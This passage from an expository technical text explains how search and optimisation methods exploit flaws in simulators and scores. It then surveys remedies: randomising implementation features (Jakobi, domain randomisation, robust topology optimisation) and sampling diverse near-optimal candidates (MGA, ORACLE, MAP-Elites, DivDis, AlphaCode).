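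One controller that evolved without noise shows why the noise mattered. In simulation it always turned exactly 90 degrees, which kept it going round the arena forever. It was blind on one side, but this did no harm on that route. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off the route and hit things.

A light-seeking controller from the runs with double noise had the opposite problem. Each of its two sensors drove the wheel on the other side, but when the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were only just lit. In the simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings, which moved the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It scored 2 for match, the lowest of all 30.

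Both controllers were exploits, but the second is more surprising because engineers often add noise to make designs robust. The extra noise was present in every trial, so the search could rely on it like any other fixed feature. Jakobi's later method therefore varies the amount of noise from one trial to the next.

### A maze made of two corridors

Jakobi tested the full method on two robots. In the first experiment, a Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the T-junction.

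The simulation contained no T-junction. The simulated robot drove down an endless corridor, and after a certain distance the program moved it into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. The robot's surroundings were then realistic in front and to the sides, but a solid wall stood behind it where the first corridor should have been. Jakobi treated that wall as an implementation feature. The sensors facing it gave their maximum reading in some trials, a low reading in others, and random numbers in others.

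He also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 centimetres, the length of the first corridor from 40 to 60 centimetres, and the robot's starting angle. To make controllers base-set robust, he changed the response of the sensors and added a constant error to the wheel speeds, so that a robot told to go straight would curve. The program had about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

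Each controller's score was its average over ten trials, and the search retested parents whenever they produced offspring, which guards against lucky scores. A run took about four hours, whereas the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then tested one typical controller 60 times in a real maze, and it turned the right way every time. In 20 of these trials the corridor was only 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

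The second robot hung from a frame, carried a camera, and had to drive towards a white triangle rather than a white square under lamps that flashed at different rates. Controllers from an earlier search on the real robot were about 80 per cent reliable in steady light but failed completely under the flashing lamps.

Jakobi didn't model the lamps. A pixel pointing at a black wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and one pointing at a white shape returned 14 or 15. Within these ranges, the values changed over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in the rest. Pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could return any value. A controller could therefore rely on white being brighter than black, but not on any particular pattern of light. The controller succeeded in 195 of 200 trials on the real robot under the flashing lamps. The robot ran out of time in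 three of the five failures.

These results are strong evidence that controllers from very crude simulations can transfer, but weaker evidence that the randomisation was the reason, because Jakobi reports no controllers that evolved in the same simulations without it. The improvement over the earlier camera controllers may also be partly due to the new network. He first tried the earlier type of network and search method in his simulation, but replaced them after repeated runs produced nothing reliable.

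Those failed runs also show a drawback of the method. Each controller has to cope with a range of simulated worlds, which is harder than coping with one real world, and the search may find no controller that can.

### Circuits on several chips

A search on real hardware uses no simulator, but its designs can still rely on features that won't be present later. Thompson's 1996 tone-detecting circuit worked less well when researchers loaded it onto a second chip of the same type. He later aimed for circuits that work across different chips and operating conditions, in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Paul Layzell, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

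In 1996 Thompson planned to have the search score each candidate on several chips at different temperatures. In such a search, what the chips have in common corresponds to the base set, and the peculiarities of any one chip are like implementation features. A circuit that scores 1 on one of five chips and 0 on the others averages 0.2, so it loses to a circuit that is mediocre on all five.

The five chips can share peculiarities, for instance if they all come from one production batch. A circuit that relies on a shared peculiarity gets full marks on every chip. An engineer can check for this by testing the circuit on a held-out sixth chip from another batch.

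The opposite approach is to let each design fit its own hardware. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe filters for mobile phones whose parts vary slightly in manufacture. An evolutionary search tunes each filter after it is made, so the manufacturer can use cheaper parts and discard fewer filters. A circuit can rely on one chip without harm if it will never run on another, but the manufacturer has to repeat the search for every unit.

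### Random colours and a robot hand

Modern robotics uses much the same method under the name *domain randomisation*. Tobin and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2017 with a neural network that located objects on a table. They trained it only on simulated images with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. The images didn't look realistic, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Varying the table's pattern in every simulated image trains the network to locate objects whatever the pattern, including that of the real table.

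In 2018 OpenAI applied the method to a robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another. The simulation varied friction, the size and weight of the block, the strength of the motors and other properties. The real hand reached a median of 13 positions in a row before it failed. OpenAI also trained a controller without randomisation, a comparison that Jakobi's experiments lacked, and it reached a median of zero.

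Training with randomisation needed about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about three years without it. The controller also had a memory, so it could use the first few movements to adjust to the block and hand it was dealing with. Without memory, it would have had to behave the same way whether or not the block was slippery.

### Varying the design itself

These methods all vary the surroundings or the hardware, but a trial can also vary the design. Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved neural networks to make a simulated four-legged robot climb over a wall. Each time the program built a network from its stored description, it added small random amounts to the connection strengths. The description stayed the same, so a network scored well only if slightly altered versions of it also worked.

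Stanton ran the search 20 times with this noise and 20 times without it. With the best-performing amount of noise, a randomly chosen result from the noisy runs had about a 75 per cent chance of beating one from the runs without noise. He then varied the friction of the floor at random, which he had not done during the search. Controllers that had evolved without noise got worse, while those that had evolved with it were not significantly affected. This method may therefore need a less complete list of what to vary.

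The evidence is less certain than Stanton's statistics suggest. He reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but the test he used can't give a value below about 10⁻¹¹ when comparing 20 runs with 20 others. He must have counted many trials of the same controller as independent. Random friction in a simulator is also only a stand-in for a real floor. The noise made no difference to ordinary performance when the height of the wall rose and fell regularly during the search, perhaps because that variation already favoured robust controllers.

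Structural engineers vary the design more systematically. In *robust topology optimisation*, which Ole Sigmund and others developed around 2010, the program makes a thinned and a thickened version of each structure to represent manufacturing errors. It simulates both along with the intended shape and scores the structure by the worst of the three results.

For example, the ordinary score is the same for one bar 5 millimetres wide and five bars 1 millimetre wide under a simple pull. If manufacture removes 0.2 millimetres from every side, the thick bar keeps 92 per cent of its width and the thin bars keep 60 per cent, so the robust score favours the thick bar. The robust score also discourages checkerboards, because solid squares that touch only at their corners separate when the program thins them.

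If only stiffness matters, the thinned version is always the worst, since adding material never makes a structure less stiff. The program then needs to simulate only that version. The thickened version matters for parts that have to bend, such as a flexible clip, which can become too stiff. Neither version covers errors that differ from place to place, such as a single strut that comes out too thin.

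Scoring by the worst version is stricter than scoring by the average. In the example with the quirk, a controller that scores 0.9 without it can win on average if the quirk holds at least half the time. If only the worst trial counts, the winner has to score at least 0.95 without the quirk.

### Choosing what to vary, and how widely

Someone still has to decide what to vary. Jakobi says the hardest part of making implementation features unreliable is finding them, because most are by-products of building the model and easy to miss. The soft robots that got free energy from the ground exploited the simulator's long time steps. Varying the step length between trials might have made the trick unreliable, but only if somebody had suspected the time steps. The transferability approach relies less on knowing what to vary, because it tests some candidates on the real robot to predict which others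 will transfer.

The width of the ranges matters too. Suppose a search chooses one speed for a robot to take a bend with a radius of 1 metre. The robot slips if its speed exceeds √(9.8μ) metres per second, where μ is the friction between its wheels and the floor. If the real floor has a friction of 0.5, the limit is 2.2 metres per second. An engineer who isn't sure of the friction might vary it from 0.4 to 0.6, and a robot that must never slip then has to stay below about 2.0. With a range of 0.1 to 1.0, it has to stay below about 1.0, less than half the speed that the real floor allows.

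Scoring by the average produces a riskier design. Suppose the score is the robot's speed if it gets round the bend and zero if it slips, and the friction is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0. The best speed is about 1.8 metres per second, at which the robot slips on 26 per cent of the floors. The extra speed on the other floors outweighs those failures. A robot that could measure the friction first would not face this trade-off, and memory gave OpenAI's hand a similar advantage.

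Wide ranges may also rule out good designs that depend on real features of the world. Jakobi points out that evolution in a minimal simulation cannot use any feature that the programmer left out, whereas Thompson's circuit had used the physics of its chip.

Randomisation also can't add physics that the simulator lacks. Suppose the simulation of the pipe bracket calculates only stiffness, and an engineer varies the load and the stiffness of the steel by 20 per cent either way. Each change multiplies every bracket's result by the same factor, so the bracket with slender struts still scores best. The simulation can't penalise it for buckling unless someone adds buckling to the model.

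## Remedy trials: sampling diverse candidates

If a simulation doesn't model buckling, engineers can use it unchanged and search for five good brackets instead of one. The five should score nearly as well as the best and differ from each other as much as possible. The engineers then make all five and load them until they fail. The simulation only has to rule out brackets that aren't stiff enough, because the engineers use the physical tests to choose among the five.

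### Five candidates or five copies

Suppose half the designs in the near-optimal set are good in use, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the rest. One design picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and five picked independently have a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent, chance of including at least one good design. Now suppose the search instead returns one design and four slight variations of it, and that if the first is bad, each variation has only a 5 per cent chance of being good. The chance that the five include a good design is then 59 per cent, only 9 percentage points higher than if the first were tested alone.

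Good designs may also be rarer. If only a tenth of the set is good, five independent designs will include at least one good one 41 per cent of the time, and raising that to 90 per cent takes 22 designs.

Running the same search five times may not give this much variety, because the encoding can make the strut lean left in nearly every run. A program that looks for the greatest difference in the strut's direction should find one bracket with a strut that leans left and another with a strut that leans right. The rerun test shows which designs a search tends to return, while diverse sampling looks for other designs the evaluator would accept.

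### Modelling to generate alternatives

The idea comes from public planning. *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, published in 1979, argued that planning models leave out important concerns, so the best plan may be one that the model ranks as inferior. Three years later, E. Downey Brill and two colleagues described a remedy in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* and tried it on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission. Their method, Hop, Skip and Jump, works roughly like this when the score is a cost:

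1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Choose a slack, such as 5 per cent, and accept any plan that costs at most that much more.
3. Within this limit, find the plan that makes the least use of whatever the earlier plans used.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are enough plans.

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts of power. Each megawatt costs €1 million from wind, €1.02 million from solar panels and €1.05 million from gas. The cheapest plan uses only wind and costs €100 million. With a slack of 5 per cent, the program can replace all the wind with solar, for €102 million. If it then minimises wind and solar together, it returns an all-gas plan for €105 million. The three plans share no power source. With a slack of 1 per cent, solar could replace only half of the wind, and gas only a fifth.

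In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) applied the approach to a model of Europe's electricity supply with 100 regions. The cheapest fully renewable system cost €246 billion a year. They minimised and maximised the capacity of each technology in turn, with slacks from 0.5 to 10 per cent, instead of using Hop, Skip and Jump.

| Cost slack | What becomes possible |
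|---|---|
| 0.5% | Changing onshore wind by about 200 gigawatts, or offshore wind by about 150 |
| 1% | Cutting solar capacity by a third |
| 4% | Building no onshore wind |
| 7.5% | Building no offshore wind |
| 10% | Building no solar |

Each row changes one technology and lets the model readjust the others, so a system can't combine all the options. Even with a slack of 10 per cent, every fully renewable system needed over 500 gigawatts of wind, some hydrogen storage and some new transmission lines, but none needed batteries.

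The table also serves as a series of forcing checks. For example, building no wind turbines on land, where people may object to having them near their homes, adds at most 4 per cent to the cost. The cheapest plan includes onshore turbines, but a government may think the saving too small to justify the conflict.

All these figures rest on a single set of cost estimates, which could easily be wrong by more than the slack. In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, Neumann and Brown (2021) solved more than 50,000 versions of the planning problem with different costs, varying the yearly cost of battery storage, for example, from €30 to €125 per kilowatt. They still found a wide choice of systems near the minimum cost.

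### How much of the set the alternatives cover

A handful of different plans may still leave out the one people would have preferred. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) measured this risk on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, using the capacities of six kinds of power plant.

Their method tracks two regions. All plans in the inner region are near-optimal, and the outer region contains every near-optimal plan. At each step, the program takes the point in the outer region that is farthest from the inner one and finds the nearest near-optimal plan. Adding this plan can enlarge the inner region. If the original point was not near-optimal, the program also cuts it out of the outer region. The remaining distance between the regions limits how different an undiscovered plan can be.

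After 144 steps of ORACLE, any undiscovered plan had to be within 0.1 gigawatts of the inner region in each of the six capacities. Five common methods, including Hop, Skip and Jump, did not bring this limit below 1 gigawatt in 200 steps. The comparison favours ORACLE because ORACLE chooses its steps to reduce this limit. Three of the other methods had inner regions of about the same volume as ORACLE's, so they had found most of the set, although their limits were too loose to prove it.

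Hop, Skip and Jump did much worse. One near-optimal plan had a lot of gas, wind and solar power, and the method found nothing close to it. According to Turan and colleagues, a planner who saw only its results might wrongly conclude that a system with a lot of wind should have no gas or solar.

ORACLE slows down as the regions become more complicated. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, proved that the farthest point is always at a corner of the outer region, so the program only has to check the corners. On a European model with eight technologies, finding this point took at most 7 seconds, while ORACLE needed over 8 hours by its 94th step.

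These guarantees require a convex problem, in which any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses this property to map which plans for importing energy carriers cost within 10 per cent of the minimum. Bracket design lacks this property, because averaging a left-leaning and a right-leaning bracket gives one with two half-thickness struts, which may be much worse than either.

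### A grid of different behaviours

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, does not need convexity. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few features that describe how a design looks or behaves, and divide their possible values into a grid.
2. Score some random designs and put each one in the cell that matches its features.
3. Pick a design from the grid, change it at random and score the result.
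4. Keep the new design if its cell is empty or if it beats the design already there, then return to step 3.

If the grid is based on the strut's direction, the search never compares a left-leaning bracket with a right-leaning one, so it keeps the best it finds of each. The grid can also contain poor designs, because some cells may have no good ones. An engineer who wants only near-optimal designs still has to decide how far below the best score a design may fall.

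In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret used such a grid to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. The features were the fractions of time each leg touched the ground. Each feature had five levels, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A search in a simulation of the undamaged robot filled about 13,000 of the cells with different ways of walking.

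After damage, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed. It measured the real speed, then revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stopped when a tested gait was nearly as fast as the highest speed it still predicted for the others. The robot found a working gait in less than two minutes for five kinds of damage, including a missing leg.

The simulation included no damage. A gait that barely used one leg might have been slower than the best gait on an intact robot, but the grid kept it anyway, and it was useful when the robot lost that leg. The features suited this purpose well because they recorded how the robot used each leg. A grid that sorted gaits by the height of the robot's body might have kept fewer alternatives.

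### Learning which designs will transfer

The transferability approach, which Sylvain Koos, Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux described in 2013, uses real tests during the search. The search occasionally runs a controller on the real robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. A model then learns to predict this difference for other controllers. According to Stanton's summary, it does so from descriptions of their behaviour. For example, if a hopping controller falls over in reality, the model predicts a larger difference for other controllers that hop.

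The search looks for controllers with both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference between simulation and reality. It returns a range of compromises between the two, so the engineer can give up some speed for a controller that is more likely to work on the real robot. Koos and colleagues tested the approach on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one. It needed only about ten trials on the real robot to find efficient controllers that transferred well.

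Ten trials will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100 attempts. The predictions are also doubtful for behaviour unlike anything the real robot has tried.

### Heads that disagree

For a trained model, a real test can be as simple as asking someone for the correct answer to a new example. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis to need only a few such answers. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, that each make their own prediction.

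All the heads learn to label the training photographs correctly. Training also uses unlabelled photographs from the setting where the model will be used. On these, it makes the heads' answers as statistically independent as possible, so that one head's answer is little help in predicting another's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another head could rely on the same feature.

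Someone then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head with the most correct answers. With two heads and two possible labels, exactly one head is right whenever they disagree. If the better head is right in 90 per cent of these cases, three labels will identify it 97 per cent of the time.

In one test, models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Every training photograph showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each model did worst. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4 per cent, while two separately trained networks reached 34.8 per cent. Using labels to choose between the two networks raised their accuracy only to 36.0 per cent, because they were nearly copies of each other.

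On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, DivDis was 90.4 per cent accurate at a new hospital, compared with 86.7 per cent for the next best method. It did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where its accuracy on the hardest group was 55 per cent. Another method reached 81 per cent on that group when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but 41 per cent without them.

DivDis also needs unlabelled examples in which the competing clues indicate different labels. If every unlabelled photograph also showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, heads that relied on the bird and heads that relied on the background would give the same answers.

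### Programs and molecules

For programs, new inputs can serve the same purpose as the unlabelled photographs. The two leap-year rules pass the same tests, but a computer can search for a year on which they give different answers, such as 1900. The programmer then only has to say whether 1900 was a leap year.

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system from 2022, used a similar method in programming contests. It generated up to a million programs for a problem and discarded those that failed the example tests. It ran the rest on new inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs, which did not require knowing the correct outputs. It then submitted at most ten programs, taken from different groups to avoid wasting attempts on programs that behaved alike.

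More recent systems instead use variety mostly to keep the search from getting stuck. AlphaEvolve (2025) does this by storing its programs in a way that borrows from MAP-Elites, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) does it by rejecting new programs that are too similar to existing ones. A user who takes only the highest-scoring program gets no choice about qualities the score leaves out.

Molecule searches often return many similar molecules. In *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design* (2024), Renz and two colleagues therefore counted only high-scoring molecules that differed from one another by at least a set amount. When computing time or the number of molecules scored was limited, neural networks that generate molecules as text found the most of these. Diversity matters to a laboratory that can make only a few candidates, because similar molecules are likely to fail for the same reason.

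### Asking only the questions that matter

Sometimes the evaluator is incomplete because the person who described the problem left something out. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-Guided Clarification*, collected topology-optimisation examples from research papers that left such gaps, for instance about exactly where a load acts. An engineer could guess the missing details or ask about all of them. Their program asks only if the answer would affect whether it can accept a design:

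1. List the complete versions of the problem that fit the description.
2. Optimise a design for each version, and calculate how well it would do under the others.
3. Accept a design if its compliance is at most 5 per cent above the best known for every version that is still possible.
4. If no design passes, ask a question, discard the versions that the answer rules out, and return to step 3.

In step 4, the program chooses the question whose worst possible answer would leave it closest to an acceptable design.

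The program compares designs because the best attainable scores can hide the problem. In an example from Yang and Wang, an engineer divides one unit of material between two springs, in shares x and 1 − x. A spring's stiffness is the cube of its share, and the forces on the springs are θ² and (1 − θ)². The compliance is

θ⁴/x³ + (1 − θ)⁴/(1 − x)³.

For any θ between 0 and 1, the best choice is x = θ, which gives a compliance of 1, so the engineer cannot infer θ from the best score. But if the engineer assumes that θ is 0.5 and it is really 0.2, the compliance is 3.29, more than three times the best.

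Yang and Wang tested the program on 36 tasks, with 134 possible versions in all. In 26 tasks, the design for the most obvious version failed under at least one other version. They treated each version in turn as the intended one and simulated correct answers to the questions. Asking about every detail took 188 questions, and their program took 105, not counting a few that every method had to ask.

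Most of this saving came from trying a single design optimised for all versions together before asking any questions, rather than from having several designs. Checking only the design for the most obvious version, and asking a question whenever it failed, took 117 questions. Trying the jointly optimised design instead reduced the total to 75.

Avoiding questions also takes computing time. Compared with asking every question, a faster version of the program optimised about 4.6 extra designs for each question it avoided, so asking is easier when someone can answer immediately. The check also covers only the listed versions, and some decisions depended on the mesh. In one task, the best design's worst excess compliance rose from 1 to 13 per cent on a finer mesh.

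### When every candidate has the same defect

Diverse sampling can't help if every near-optimal design has the same defect. Suppose the best zinc-coated bracket is 6 per cent less stiff than the best bare one. With a slack of 2 per cent, all five candidates will be bare, however different their shapes. A slack of 10 per cent would admit some coated brackets, but the program might still return five bare ones unless it counted the coating as a difference.

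A wider slack is less useful against exploits, because exploits can score far higher than any legitimate design. In the Jitskit trial, a data store that kept no values ran 37 times as fast. Even a slack of 90 per cent below that score would exclude a legitimate store.

Searching for diverse designs can also make errors more likely, because it favours unusual designs, for which an evaluator's scores are often least reliable. Physical tests can catch these errors in a bracket, but nobody can test a national energy system for 2050 in advance.

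Someone also has to decide which differences between designs count. Five brackets that differ only in colour are diverse by a measure that includes colour, but the differences don't matter to the person fitting them. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, point out that modellers have to choose which features to vary without knowing which trade-offs matter most in practice. They propose involving the people affected while the program is generating designs.

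People can't compare an unlimited number of options, and the 2019 study of Europe's electricity produced 1,968 near-optimal systems. *MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) presents experimental evidence that people working with a model decide better when they see a few different alternatives than a set of similar ones.

The optimiser's curse also applies to the final tests. When five brackets are equally strong, the highest of five measurements overstates the winner's strength by about 1.2 standard deviations of the measurement error on average, so the engineer should test the chosen bracket again before relying on the result.
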